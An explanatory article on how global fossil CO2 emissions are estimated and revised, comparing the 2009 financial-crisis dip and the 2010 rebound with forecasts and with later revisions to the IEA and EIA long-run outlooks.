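# The 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic in global CO2 emissions data and forecasts

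## How annual CO2 emissions are counted and what a dip can mean

Global fossil CO2 emissions are the carbon dioxide people release by burning coal, oil and gas and through industrial processes such as cement making. The total excludes emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes, which researchers count separately. It has grown in most years since 1960 and reached about 38 billion tonnes of CO2 (GtCO2) in 2024. It has fallen by more than 1% in a year only twice this century. The first fall was in 2009, after the 2008 banking crisis pushed the world economy into recession, and the second was in 2020, when governments closed workplaces and borders to slow COVID-19. Both times, emissions rose above their previous peak within two years.

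After a sudden fall in emissions, forecasters must decide whether to treat it as a temporary deviation, a lasting drop in level or the start of a new trend. Over ten years, that choice can change the projection by more than the fall itself.

| | Financial crisis | COVID-19 pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the fall | 32.05 GtCO2 (2008) | 37.09 GtCO2 (2019) |
| Year of the fall | 31.51 (2009), −1.7% | 35.16 (2020), −5.2% |
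| One year later | 33.32 (2010), +5.7% | 36.87 (2021), +4.9% |
| Two years later | 34.48 (2011), +3.5% | 37.53 (2022), +1.8% |
| First year above the old peak | 2010 | 2022 |

These totals come from Openclimatedata's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), a web edition of the annual series from the Global Carbon Project, a network of researchers. The original figures are in tonnes of carbon; multiplying by 3.664 gives tonnes of CO2.

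### From fuel statistics to a yearly total

Statisticians estimate CO2 emissions from fuel use rather than measuring them at every chimney and exhaust pipe. For each country and each fuel, they add production and imports, then subtract exports, additions to stocks and the "bunker" fuel used by international ships and aircraft, which the global account lists separately. They also adjust for fuel not used for energy, such as bitumen for roads. The result is the amount the country used, which they multiply by the fuel's carbon content and by the share of that carbon that oxidises.

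In *Annual estimates of global and national CO2 emissions from fossil fuels*, Briggs, Gilfillan and colleagues convert 224 million tonnes of Chinese coal into 169 million tonnes of carbon, or about 0.75 tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal. When the coal burns, each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms, so the mass of carbon is multiplied by 3.664 to get the mass of CO2. One tonne of this coal therefore produces about 2.8 tonnes of CO2.

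Some CO2 emissions don't come from burning fuel for energy. Cement makers heat limestone, which gives off CO2 regardless of the kiln's fuel. Lime, glass and steel production release CO2 from carbonates in the same way, and aluminium smelters release it as they slowly use up their carbon electrodes. In Openclimatedata's breakdown by fuel, converted to GtCO2, emissions in 2024 were 15.8 from coal, 12.5 from oil, 8.0 from natural gas, 1.5 from cement, 0.4 from gas flared at wells and refineries, and 0.4 from everything else, for a total of 38.6.

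The Global Carbon Project's headline figure for the same year is 37.8 Gt. It differs from the figure in the table above because the Project subtracts cement carbonation from its fossil total and the table does not. Cement carbonation is the slow absorption of CO2 from the air by finished concrete, which came to about 0.8 Gt in 2024.

### Four publishers, different coverage

The global totals that most people quote come from four sources: the Global Carbon Project; the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich-country governments on energy; the Energy Institute, a professional body that took over BP's yearly statistical review; and EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database.

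Datasets of annual CO2 emissions cover different sources. According to *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), the Energy Institute's series and the IEA's "CO2 emissions from fuel combustion" generally count only emissions from burning fuel, while EDGAR and the Global Carbon Project try to cover every fossil source. Even those two have differed slightly in what they include. The Project, for example, lacks worldwide data on lime and counts glass and ceramics only in industrialised countries.

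Cement and the "everything else" category came to 1.9 GtCO2 in 2024, the same amount by which total emissions fell in 2020. Someone who took 2019 from the Global Carbon Project and 2020 from a combustion-only series could therefore roughly double the pandemic's apparent effect without noticing. An IEA projection needs to be compared with an IEA outcome, and a Global Carbon Budget figure with another from the same budget.

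Most disagreement between publishers is of this harmless kind. In *A comparison of estimates of global carbon dioxide emissions*, Andrew (2020) adjusted the main datasets to cover roughly the same sources, and the range between their global totals shrank to 5%. He warns against reading the raw range as a measure of uncertainty, because much of it comes from decisions about what to include. But the datasets share many inputs, so close agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

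Andrew also notes that the IEA's 2016 figure for India covers April 2016 to March 2017, because India reports by financial year. The effects of a shock that arrives in the spring are therefore split between years slightly differently for India than for China or the United States.

### Why the past keeps changing

Much of this work relies on the UN's energy statistics, which take two or three years to finalize. The Global Carbon Project estimates emissions for the missing years using growth rates from the Energy Institute, then replaces individual countries' figures where it has better data, such as an official national inventory.

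The Project estimates emissions for the year still in progress with a nowcast, which uses whatever data arrive quickly. For the 2025 edition, the team used monthly energy statistics for the European Union, a short-term government outlook for the United States and official growth rates for China. Most other countries lack such timely data, so for their coal and cement emissions Friedlingstein and colleagues used the International Monetary Fund's economic growth projections and assumed that emissions per unit of output would keep changing as before. This shortcut is sensible in an ordinary year but riskier in a crisis, which may disrupt that trend.

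Later data then replace the stopgaps. Each published version of a series is called a data vintage, and a new vintage can change the figure for any year. Briggs and colleagues compared 11 yearly releases of the UN database and found that revisions cluster in the first few years after publication, though 29% of them changed values that were at least ten years old. Revisions usually change the world total only slightly. In one widely used series, the 2014 total was first published as 9,047 million tonnes of carbon, and three versions later it was 9,024, or 0.3% lower.

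Figures for individual countries can change much more. The largest cut to a coal figure that Briggs and colleagues found was the 224 million tonnes taken off China's reported 2009 production in the example above. That coal corresponds to 169 million tonnes of carbon, more than the entire measured fall in world emissions that year, about 147 million tonnes. A correction of that size to a single year could make a global dip appear in the data or disappear from it.

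Estimates of past emissions can change because the method changes, even when the fuel data hardly do. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains that the 2026 edition of the budget raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 GtCO2 a year, largely because the researchers now think concrete reabsorbs less CO2. Using the same method for both years, the 2026 edition projects that emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 GtCO2. Comparing that projection with the 2025 edition's figure of 38.1 GtCO2 for 2025 would wrongly suggest a small rise.

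A chart on CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a page from Australia's national science agency, puts the 2009 and 2020 falls in emissions at 1.5% and 5.7%, while the raw totals give 1.7% and 5.2%. Most of the difference comes from leap years. The extra day of fuel burning in 2008 makes the 2009 drop look slightly too large, and the extra day in 2020 makes that year's drop look too small. The Global Carbon Project corrects for the extra day. Making this correction and subtracting cement carbonation changes 1.7% to 1.5% and 5.2% to 5.6%. Newer data probably account for the remaining tenth of a point in the 2020 figure.

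### How a 5% error can coexist with a believable 2% fall

Friedlingstein and colleagues put the uncertainty in total global fossil CO2 emissions at ±5% (one standard deviation), meaning they judge there is about a 68% chance that the true figure lies within that range. For 2024, the range is 37.8 ± 1.8 GtCO2. The 1.8 GtCO2 margin is almost as large as the fall in emissions in 2020 and more than three times the 2009 fall of 0.5 GtCO2.

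Much of the possible error in annual emissions totals is in the same direction every year, so it affects the change between years less than the totals themselves. Suppose true emissions fall from 100 to 95, but statisticians use a carbon content that is 4% too high. They record 104 and 98.8, which is still a fall of exactly 5%, because the shared error cancels when one year is divided by the other. If the errors in neighbouring years were independent, two errors of 5% would combine into an error of about 7% on the change between them, and the recorded falls would mean very little.

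Errors that affect only one year, such as a misreported change in coal stocks or a late correction like the Chinese one, do not cancel out in the year-to-year change. A nowcast of that change therefore still needs a range. For 2026, the Global Carbon Project's range runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, about one percentage point either side of the central estimate. A margin of that size is small compared with the fall in 2020 but larger than a fall of 0.4%.

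### Splitting emissions into four factors

The standard way to ask why emissions changed is the Kaya identity, named after the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO2 = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO2 ÷ energy)

A hypothetical country has 10 million people and a GDP of $20,000 per person. Its economy uses 5 megajoules of energy per dollar of GDP and emits 60 grams of CO2 per megajoule. Multiplying these four numbers gives annual emissions of 60 million tonnes of CO2. If a recession cuts GDP per person by 4% and nothing else changes, emissions drop to 57.6 million tonnes, then return to 60 million when GDP per person recovers. If the country instead cuts its CO2 per megajoule by 4% by closing some coal plants, emissions also drop to 57.6 million tonnes, but an economic recovery does not reverse that drop.

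So two equal falls in emissions can be followed by quite different trends, and the factors give a first clue to which trend to expect. But the identity is true by construction, since population, GDP and energy all cancel out, so it can't establish what caused a fall. The factors also move together. A recession that hits steel and construction harder than offices will lower energy use per dollar of GDP even if no one has become more efficient. Friedlingstein and colleagues use the identity for a "first order understanding", which seems about right.

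### Three readings of the same fall

If emissions are 100 in year 0 and grow 2% a year, they reach 102 in year 1. If a shock makes them fall 5% instead, they drop to 95.

A temporary dip is a fall after which emissions return to the path they would otherwise have followed. After a level shift, growth resumes at the old 2% but from a lower starting point, so emissions stay below their earlier path. A trend change is a lasting change in the growth rate; the example below uses an illustrative drop to 1%.

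| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 102.0 | 106.1 | 112.6 | 124.3 |
| Temporary dip, over by year 3 | 95.0 | 106.1 | 112.6 | 124.3 |
| Level shift | 95.0 | 98.8 | 104.9 | 115.8 |
| Trend change to 1% growth | 95.0 | 96.9 | 99.9 | 104.9 |

Ten years after the fall, the highest and lowest readings are 19 points apart, nearly four times the size of the original drop. Cumulative emissions also matter because CO2 accumulates in the air. Over years 1 to 11, the level shift avoids about 85 units of emissions compared with no shock, close to a full year's emissions at the starting rate. A dip that is fully reversed within two years avoids roughly 10 units.

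The forecaster has to choose early, but in year 3 the level shift and the trend change are only 2 points apart, a difference that a routine revision to one large country's statistics could obscure. The patterns can also combine. If emissions return fully to the old path in year 2 and then grow at 1%, they reach 113.8 in year 11, close to the level-shift figure for that year.

A return above the old peak does not by itself show which of the three readings is correct. In the example, emissions climb back above 100 under all of them: by year 3 after a temporary dip, in year 4 after a level shift and in year 7 after the trend change. The readings differ in how far emissions end up from the counterfactual path, meaning the emissions that would have occurred without the shock. Nobody can observe that path, so researchers have to estimate it, usually by extending the growth of earlier years, and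 the result depends on which years they pick. Emissions grew by 5.7% in 2010 and 4.9% in 2021, well above the pace before each shock (about 3% a year from 2000 to 2008 and just over 1% from 2010 to 2019), so some catching up took place both times. Judging whether it was complete is harder and calls for the statistical models that separate the three readings.

A single year's emissions can also reflect both a temporary dip and a trend change. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 1.9% drop in oil emissions, which looks like a temporary dip because it is likely a short-term response to the Iran conflict, which closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. It also estimates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now cancel about two-thirds of the growth in emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, which looks like a trend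 change still under way. Glen Peters, one of the researchers, argues that one year's drop counts as a peak only if structural change is behind it, and he does not think the present changes are large enough to guarantee a peak.

### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen. The Global Carbon Project's figure for 2026 is a forecast. It has a central value and a range, and its accuracy can be checked against the final statistics.

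Most long-run figures for emissions are scenario projections, which give the emissions that would follow if certain assumptions about policy, economic growth and prices held. The IEA's old Reference Scenario assumed that governments would adopt no new policies, and its present Stated Policies Scenario assumes the policies now in place or firmly announced. If a government later passes a major climate law, emissions can come in far below such a projection even if the projection was right about what would have happened under its assumptions.

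That defence has limits, because planners and journalists routinely use the central scenario as a forecast, and some of its inputs, especially GDP growth, are forecasts. A fair check has to identify which part was wrong. If GDP per person grew more slowly than the modellers assumed, they made an economic forecasting error, whereas if CO2 per unit of energy fell faster because of subsidies introduced after they wrote, their assumption about policy no longer held. When a crisis suddenly cuts emissions, a team that completed its inputs shortly beforehand will publish a path that is already too high in its first year.

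## The 2009 fall and the 2010 rebound

In the current data from Friedlingstein and colleagues, global fossil CO2 emissions grew by 3.0% in 2007 but only 1.7% in 2008. They fell almost exactly to their 2007 level in 2009, then rebounded in 2010. Forecasters overestimated the fall and underestimated the rebound. In late 2009 they expected emissions to fall by nearly 3% that year, and a year later the Global Carbon Project expected a rise of just over 3% for 2010.

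### The slowdown of 2008

Very high oil prices slowed emissions in 2008 until the summer, and from then on the financial crisis slowed them by cutting industrial production. *Global CO2 emissions*, a June 2009 assessment by the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), reports that oil consumption fell 7% in the United States, where petrol prices that summer were almost double their 2007 level. World oil consumption, excluding biofuels, fell 0.6%, the first decline since 1992.

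The financial crisis hit coal and steel. World steel output grew 2%, compared with annual growth of about 8% earlier in the decade. In China, growth in steel output dropped from 16% to 2%, and growth in cement output from 9.5% to 2.5%. China's emissions still rose 6%, their smallest increase since 2001.

The year 2008 is an awkward baseline because expensive oil and several months of recession had already held emissions down that year. The change from 2008 to 2009 leaves out that part of the shock.

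### Successive estimates for 2009

The IEA published an early estimate in October 2009, during UN climate talks in Bangkok. The IEA's *From financial crisis to 450 ppm* said that emissions could fall that year "by as much as 3%", and that in 2020 they would be 5% lower than the agency had projected a year before. Newspapers reported the upper limit as the forecast, as in Vidal's (2009) *Carbon emissions will fall 3% due to recession, say world energy analysts*. According to Vidal, three-quarters of the reduction came from lower industrial activity and the rest from a switch to renewable and nuclear energy.

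A month later the Global Carbon Project projected a 2.8% fall. Scoop's *2008 Carbon Budget Highlights*, a reprint of the Project's summary, says that the researchers expected emissions to start growing again only in 2011.

The first estimates made after the year had ended were much smaller. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *No growth in total global CO2 emissions in 2009* (2010) put the change at roughly zero. According to the text on ThinkToSustain, the agency calculated a slight decrease, but after correcting for the leap day in 2008, it judged the remainder to be within the uncertainty of the data. In November 2010, *Update on CO2 emissions* (Friedlingstein, Houghton and colleagues, 2010) put the fall at 1.3%.

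Norwegian researchers had reached the same 1.3% figure using a quick method, described in BlueSci's *Global CO2 emissions on the decline*. They took the data series from the Carbon Dioxide Information Analysis Center, a US archive whose published figures ran two or three years behind, and extended it with BP's annual energy statistics.

Two more estimates of the fall followed in 2011. PBL's *Long-term trend in global CO2 emissions; 2011 report* (2011) gives 1%. *Rapid growth in CO2 emissions after the 2008–2009 global financial crisis* (Peters, Marland, Le Quéré and colleagues, 2012), a letter published online in December 2011, gives 1.4%.

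| Published | Source | Change in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | IEA (forecast) | as much as −3% |
| November 2009 | Global Carbon Project (forecast) | −2.8% |
| Mid-2010 | Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency | about 0% |
| November 2010 | Friedlingstein and colleagues | −1.3% |
| September 2011 | PBL | −1% |
| December 2011 | Peters and colleagues | −1.4% |
| May 2026 | Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2025 budget | −1.7% |

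The IEA's later figures also show a smaller fall than it had forecast. *IEA CO2 Emissions Update 2010* (dana1981 and Abraham, 2011) gives the agency's totals as 29.4 GtCO2 for 2008 and 29 GtCO2 for 2009, a drop of about 1.4%.

Revisions changed the estimated level of 2009 emissions more than the estimated fall that year. The Mail & Guardian, reporting on the 2010 update, gave the 2009 total as 30.8 GtCO2, and the current figure is 31.5. This upward revision of 0.7 GtCO2 is larger than the 2009 fall. The estimated fall changed only from 1.3% to 1.7%, a difference of about 35 million tonnes of carbon. The single correction to China's 2009 coal production that Briggs and colleagues found was nearly five times as large as this difference.

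The 2009 fall in emissions, about 0.15 billion tonnes of carbon, was too small to detect in atmospheric measurements because the amount of carbon that land ecosystems absorb varies much more from year to year. According to Peters and colleagues, land uptake in 2010 was more than 1 billion tonnes below its level in the previous two years, mostly because of natural variation. Researchers therefore had to rely on energy statistics.

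### Why the projection overshot

The Global Carbon Project's 2009 projection was a simple sum, so its error is easy to trace. The researchers took the International Monetary Fund's October forecast that world GDP would fall 1.1% and assumed that carbon intensity (CO2 per unit of GDP) would keep improving at its 30-year average of 1.7% a year. Adding the two gives a 2.8% fall in emissions.

The GDP and carbon intensity inputs both made the emissions forecast too low, but carbon intensity contributed more to the error. It improved by only 0.7%, according to *Global carbon emissions could reach record levels in 2010*, a University of Exeter statement on the 2010 update. With emissions down 1.3%, that implies GDP fell by about 0.6%, at the low end of the 0.6–0.8% that BlueSci reports. GDP therefore explains about half a point of the 1.5-point error, and carbon intensity a full point.

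Carbon intensity improved so little partly because emerging economies, which emit more CO2 per dollar, accounted for a larger share of world GDP, and partly because the world relied more on coal. The first effect can be large even if every country keeps improving as usual. Suppose rich countries have a GDP of 60 and emit 0.4 units of CO2 per unit of GDP, while emerging economies have a GDP of 40 and emit 0.8. World emissions are 56. A recession then cuts GDP by 4% in the rich countries while it grows 3.5% in the emerging ones, so world GDP falls 1%. If every country also cuts its carbon intensity by 1.7%, the Project's method predicts that emissions will fall 2.7%, but they fall only 1.4%, to 55.2.

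These numbers are invented, but the mechanism applies to any recession that mostly hits countries with low carbon intensity. A single global trend hides this mechanism, and projecting each large economy separately would have avoided at least this part of the error.

A more recent trend in carbon intensity would also have made the projection more accurate. Peters and colleagues found that carbon intensity had improved by only 0.9% a year since 2000. Combined with the same GDP forecast, that rate gives a fall in emissions of 2.0%, close to the current estimate of 1.7%. This result relies partly on hindsight, since their average includes 2009 and 2010. Later data also reduce the original projection's error from 1.5 to 1.1 percentage points, because they put the actual fall at 1.7%.

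In Eco-Business' *Carbon emissions dip in 2009, to jump in 2010*, Pep Canadell, the Project's executive director, called the result a "real surprise" because the team had expected a bigger dip.

### Large falls in rich countries, growth elsewhere

The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) estimated that emissions in OECD countries and Russia fell by 7% in 2009, or about 800 million tonnes of CO2. Emissions growth in China and India offset nearly all of this decline. In rich countries, the decline was concentrated in heavy industry and power generation. PBL reported that emissions from plants covered by the EU's emissions trading scheme fell 11.6%. In the United States, emissions from burning fuel in industry fell 11% and those from power generation fell 9%.

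The next table combines figures from PBL's 2010 and 2011 reports. The figures for China and India in 2009 come from the 2010 report. EU-15 means the countries that belonged to the European Union before its 2004 enlargement.

| | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | −13% | +6.5% |
| United States | −8% | +4% |
| EU-15 | −8% | +3% |
| Russia | −7% | +4% |
| Brazil | −5% | +12% |
| South Korea | +1% | +9% |
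| India | +6% | +9% |
| China | +9% | +10% |

Peters and colleagues used the Kyoto Protocol's list of developed countries and counted the rest as developing. Emissions in developed countries fell 1.3% in 2008 and 7.6% in 2009, then rose 3.4% in 2010. In developing countries, they rose 4.4%, 3.9% and 7.6% in the same three years. The crisis cut emissions growth in developing countries in 2009 by about 40% compared with the trend since 2000.

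Compounding these rates puts developed countries' 2010 emissions about 4.5% below their 2008 level and developing countries' emissions about 12% above theirs. The world total's quick return to a new record is therefore a poor guide to emissions in developed countries. Their fall looked more like a lasting shift to a lower level than a temporary dip, although one year of recovery is too short to tell.

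In 2010, PBL warned that industrialised countries' emissions could rise quickly towards pre-recession levels as their economies recovered (reprinted in ThinkToSustain, 2010). In 2011, it found that emissions in most of these countries had not returned to those levels. The recession also made it easier for these countries to meet their Kyoto targets, which covered average emissions over 2008–2012.

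Rich countries could have reduced emissions at home just by importing more. To check for this, Peters and colleagues also calculated consumption-based emissions, which assign the CO2 from making a product to the country that uses it. If China makes a steel beam that Germany uses, the CO2 counts towards Germany's total.

Developed countries' consumption-based emissions fell 7.9% in 2009, slightly more than the 7.6% fall within their borders. World trade shrank, and people in rich countries bought fewer carbon-intensive goods from anywhere, so the decline did not come from moving production abroad. Developing countries lost export production, but their own demand more than made up for it. Their consumption-based emissions grew 5.8%, while emissions within their borders grew 3.9%. That year, developing countries overtook developed countries in consumption-based emissions for the first time,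 and China overtook the United States.

The old pattern returned in 2010. Developed countries' consumption-based emissions rose 4.9%, against 3.4% at home, as imports recovered.

### The surge of 2010

Peters and colleagues estimate that global emissions grew by 5.9% in 2010, the highest rate since 2003. The increase of 0.51 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 1.9 GtCO2, was the largest on record in absolute terms. China accounted for 0.78 GtCO2 of it, more than the worldwide fall in 2009. The United States added 0.22 GtCO2 and India 0.18. Coal made up 52% of the growth, according to CSIRO's *Global Carbon Project annual emissions summary*.

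World GDP grew by 5.0% in 2010 in the data Peters and colleagues used, but emissions grew faster, so carbon intensity rose by 0.9%. They saw this as part of a longer deterioration. Carbon intensity had fallen by 1.4% a year between 1980 and 2000, but by only 0.9% a year after that.

A few months later, Jotzo, Burke, Wood and colleagues (2012) replied in the same journal with *Decomposing the 2010 global carbon dioxide emissions rebound*. They split carbon intensity into energy per unit of GDP and CO2 per unit of energy, and concluded that the 2010 surge was probably exceptional. Their figures cover only emissions from burning fuel, so they differ slightly from those of Peters and colleagues.

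| Average change per year | 1981–1990 | 1991–2000 | 2001–2010 | 1972–2010 | 2010 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +2.9% | +3.2% | +4.0% | +3.5% | +5.2% |
| Energy ÷ GDP | −0.9% | −1.8% | −1.4% | −1.3% | +0.4% |
| CO2 ÷ energy | −0.5% | −0.2% | +0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% |
| CO2 emissions | +1.5% | +1.1% | +2.7% | +2.0% | +5.8% |

Emissions grew 3.8 percentage points faster in 2010 than in an average year since 1972. Faster GDP growth accounts for 1.7 points of the difference, and an unusual rise in energy use per unit of GDP accounts for another 1.7. The remaining 0.4 comes from more CO2 per unit of energy. Jotzo and colleagues calculated that emissions would have grown by 3.7% if energy intensity and the fuel mix had followed their long-run averages.

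That 3.7% helps explain the second forecasting miss. In November 2010, with most of the year over, the Global Carbon Project still expected emissions to grow by just over 3%. For the second year running, the forecast was too low because it assumed that carbon intensity would improve at its usual rate. Even with exact GDP data for 2010, that assumption would have produced a forecast about two percentage points too low.

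### A worsening trend or an unusual year

Although their conclusions differ, both teams found that the annual decline in CO2 per unit of GDP was about half a percentage point slower after 2000 than in the previous two decades. Peters and colleagues found that it slowed from 1.4% to 0.9%, and the table by Jotzo and colleagues implies a change from about 1.7% to 1.2%. Part of the difference between the two teams' figures comes from method. Jotzo and colleagues explain in *Response to the Referees*, their reply to comments on their draft, that they used compound growth rates. Peters, who was one of the referees, had noted that his team divided a fitted linear trend by the mean.

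They disagree about whether 2010 belonged to that slowdown, and the decomposition supports Jotzo and colleagues. After 2000 the world kept reducing its energy use per unit of GDP at about the long-run rate, but CO2 per unit of energy, which had been falling, began to rise, largely because developing countries burned more coal. In 2010 the main departure was a jump in energy use per unit of GDP, which had risen in only three of the previous forty years and had risen faster only in 1990, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. That one-year jump is poor evidence that the slow shift towards coal was getting worse.

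The slower improvement in carbon intensity since 2000 was real, so a forecaster in 2011 had good reason to use the recent rate instead of the longer average. But treating the 2010 increase as the new trend would have been a mistake.

One referee asked whether calling the surge exceptional made the word "rebound" misleading. Jotzo and colleagues thought it didn't, because they read the earlier letter as describing a strong rebound followed by a return to the historical growth rate, which is compatible with an exceptional surge in 2010.

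### Stimulus, energy prices and momentum

Peters and colleagues gave three reasons why emissions recovered so fast. Energy prices fell quickly, governments invested heavily to restart growth, and developing economies had grown by around 7% a year for the decade before the crisis.

The argument about prices rests on a comparison with the 1970s. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, oil stayed expensive long enough for countries to change how they produced and used energy. They relied less on oil and more on natural gas, and the effect on emissions lasted. The 2008 price spike ended within months. Fossil-fuel prices were still below their 2008 level in 2010, so companies and households had less reason to save energy just as their incomes recovered. This fits the rise in energy intensity both inside and outside the OECD.

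Government spending on construction also raised emissions, because making steel and cement emits a lot of CO2. The largest example was probably China, whose government announced a 4 trillion yuan programme in November 2008, much of it for infrastructure. The timing of China's emissions growth is consistent with an effect from this spending. Growth slowed to 6% in 2008, as did growth in steel and cement production, then rose to 8% or 9% in 2009 despite weak foreign demand for Chinese goods, and reached 10% in 2010.

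But this evidence is circumstantial. Neither team calculated how many tonnes the stimulus added, in China or elsewhere, and Jotzo and colleagues list stimulus only as a possible explanation. Chinese construction also cannot explain why energy intensity rose within the OECD. Some governments had put money into clean energy, which would take longer to affect emissions, and Peters and colleagues thought it too early to judge those "green" packages.

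The third reason, earlier growth in developing countries, better explains why the world total fell so little in 2009 than why it surged in 2010. Jotzo and colleagues cut a similar point about industrialisation from their draft after a referee asked for evidence, reasoning that an existing trend cannot cause growth above the trend. Developing countries' emissions growth nearly doubled from 3.9% in 2009 to 7.6% in 2010, and the previous decade of steady growth does not explain that change.

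### The test in 2011

Peters and colleagues projected emissions growth of 3.1% for 2011, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. They used the same kind of calculation as the 2009 projection, but with the more recent trend in carbon intensity, subtracting a 0.9% improvement from expected GDP growth of 4.0%. Peters, as referee, suggested that Jotzo and colleagues make a similar estimate. Jotzo and colleagues declined because energy intensity and the fuel mix vary too much from year to year, and said only that growth had probably slowed.

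Both teams were right about the slowdown. In current data, emissions grew 3.5% in 2011, which is within Peters and colleagues' range but still well above the 2.7% average of the previous decade. Their projected total of about 9.4 billion tonnes of carbon matches today's figure. The International Monetary Fund estimated at the time that world GDP grew 3.8% in 2011, which would mean that carbon intensity improved by only about 0.3%. Outside the OECD, rising consumption and investment kept raising emissions, and emissions per unit of output had stopped improving. Global emissions growth dropped to 1.4% in 2012.

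## How energy outlooks were revised after 2009

Researchers could check the one-year forecasts of 2009 and 2010 almost at once. Agencies that publish long-run energy outlooks had the harder job of deciding how much of the recession's effect on emissions would remain in 2020 and 2030. The IEA concluded that a large part would remain in 2020 and almost none in 2030. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the US Department of Energy, eventually cut its figures for both years by about 5%.

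### The IEA's outlooks of 2008 and 2009

The IEA published *World Energy Outlook 2008* in November 2008, after the banking crisis had begun, but discussed the crisis as a financing problem "unlikely significantly to affect the long-term outlook". *World Energy Outlook 2009* was the first edition to include the recession in full.

The world totals in both editions cover CO2 from burning fuel, including fuel used by international ships and aircraft, so they are directly comparable. The table gives Reference Scenario emissions in GtCO2.

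| | 2020, 2008 edition | 2020, 2009 edition | Change | 2030, 2008 edition | 2030, 2009 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 36.4 | 34.5 | −1.9 | 40.6 | 40.2 | −0.3 |
| China | 10.0 | 9.6 | −0.4 | 11.7 | 11.6 | −0.1 |
| United States | 5.8 | 5.5 | −0.3 | 5.8 | 5.5 | −0.3 |
| India | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.4 | +0.1 |
| Russia | 1.9 | 1.7 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

The revision lowers projected emissions by 5.1% for 2020 and by 0.8% for 2030. The gap narrows because emissions are now projected to grow 1.5% a year in the 2020s, instead of the 1.1% the IEA had projected before the crisis. Most of China's reduction disappears by 2030, while the United States' reduction remains.

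The 0.8% revision to the 2030 figure coincided with the worst recession in decades, but it was only about a quarter as large as the previous year's. Between the 2007 and 2008 editions, the IEA had lowered its 2030 figure by 3.2%, mainly because it assumed higher fuel prices and added new policies.

The 2009 edition projected that world energy demand would fall slightly between 2007 and 2010 and then grow 2.5% a year until 2015. If emissions followed demand, they would have been about 28.8 Gt in 2010, at the bottom of the recession, which is 1.7 Gt below the roughly 30.5 Gt on the earlier path. The IEA's projection for 2020 was still 1.9 Gt below that path. The projection therefore resembles a level shift for the first decade and slowly returns to the earlier path only in the 2020s.

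### What the IEA attributed to the crisis

According to the IEA's *How the Energy Sector Can Deliver on a Climate Agreement in Copenhagen* (2009), an early excerpt from that year's edition, the crisis and the lower growth that followed accounted for three-quarters of the revision to the 2020 emissions forecast. Stimulus spending on low-carbon projects and other new climate policies accounted for the rest. That works out at about 1.4 Gt for the crisis and 0.5 Gt for policy.

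News reports omitted this distinction. An Agence France-Presse story, published by IndustryWeek as *Global CO2 Emissions Could See Steepest Drop in 40 Years* (2009), attributed the whole 5% to the recession, which accounted for just under 4 percentage points of it.

The projection for 2030 emissions fell mainly because the IEA assumed lower GDP growth. Its growth rates for emissions and for CO2 per unit of GDP imply that it cut its assumption for world economic growth to 2030 from about 3.3% a year to about 3.1%. Over 23 years, that difference makes the economy 4% to 5% smaller. The emissions projection fell by much less, for two reasons. Actual emissions in 2007 were about 0.3 Gt above the earlier path, so the new projection started higher. The IEA also assumed a slightly slower improvement in CO2 per unit of GDP, about 1.6% a year instead of 1.7%. These rates are rounded, so the contribution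 of each factor is approximate.

Deferred investment can lower emissions, as when a utility postpones a coal plant, or raise them, as when a household postpones replacing an old boiler. The IEA thought the crisis had temporarily slowed the construction of high-carbon equipment, but warned that people were buying fewer efficient appliances and vehicles, with long-term consequences for efficiency. It expected investment in renewable power to drop by nearly a fifth in 2009, and estimated that the drop would have been almost 30% without stimulus money. Oil and gas companies had cut their exploration and production budgets by about 19%, or more than $90 billion, which raised the prospect of a shortage and another price spike once demand recovered.

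The policy share came from measures that governments had adopted by mid-2009, including the EU's climate package of December 2008 and the US stimulus act. The IEA counted only about 10% of China's stimulus as low-carbon, most of that for railways. It left out the climate bills then before the US Congress, which never became law.

Laura Cozzi, an IEA analyst, told an audience at the Copenhagen climate conference that fossil energy use would soon resume its long-term rise after the fall under current policies (Cozzi 2009, *World Energy Outlook 2009*, slides). The agency argued that governments had a short window in which to act. For a path consistent with 2°C of warming, they would have had to cut another 3.8 Gt from 2020 emissions, twice as much as the revision had removed.

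In the 2010 edition, the IEA renamed the Reference Scenario the Current Policies Scenario and took as its central case a New Policies Scenario, in which governments cautiously carry out the pledges they had made around the Copenhagen conference. Emissions in that scenario reach a little over 35 Gt in 2035. Most of the difference between this figure and the 40.2 Gt that the 2009 edition gave for 2030 comes from counting promised policies rather than from a second revision of the outlook. Tracing the effect of the crisis beyond the 2009 edition therefore requires using the Current Policies Scenario.

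### The EIA's cut and partial reversal

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) also assumes existing laws and policies in the reference case of its annual *International Energy Outlook*. The pre-crisis figures are from the chapter *Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions* in the 2008 edition. Emissions in GtCO2 changed as follows.

| Edition | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
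| 2009 | | 40.4 |
| 2010 | 33.8 | about 39.3 |
| 2011 | 35.2 | about 40.3 |

The last two editions ran to 2035, and their 2030 figures here assume steady growth between the published values for 2020 and 2035. The 2009 figure for 2030 comes from Inside Climate News' *Global CO2 Emissions on Pace to Rise 39% by 2030* (2009).

The EIA lowered its 2020 projection by 3.2 Gt over two years, then raised it by 1.4 Gt after the 2010 rebound. Anyone who read only the 2010 edition would have concluded that the recession had cut 2020 emissions by almost 9%.

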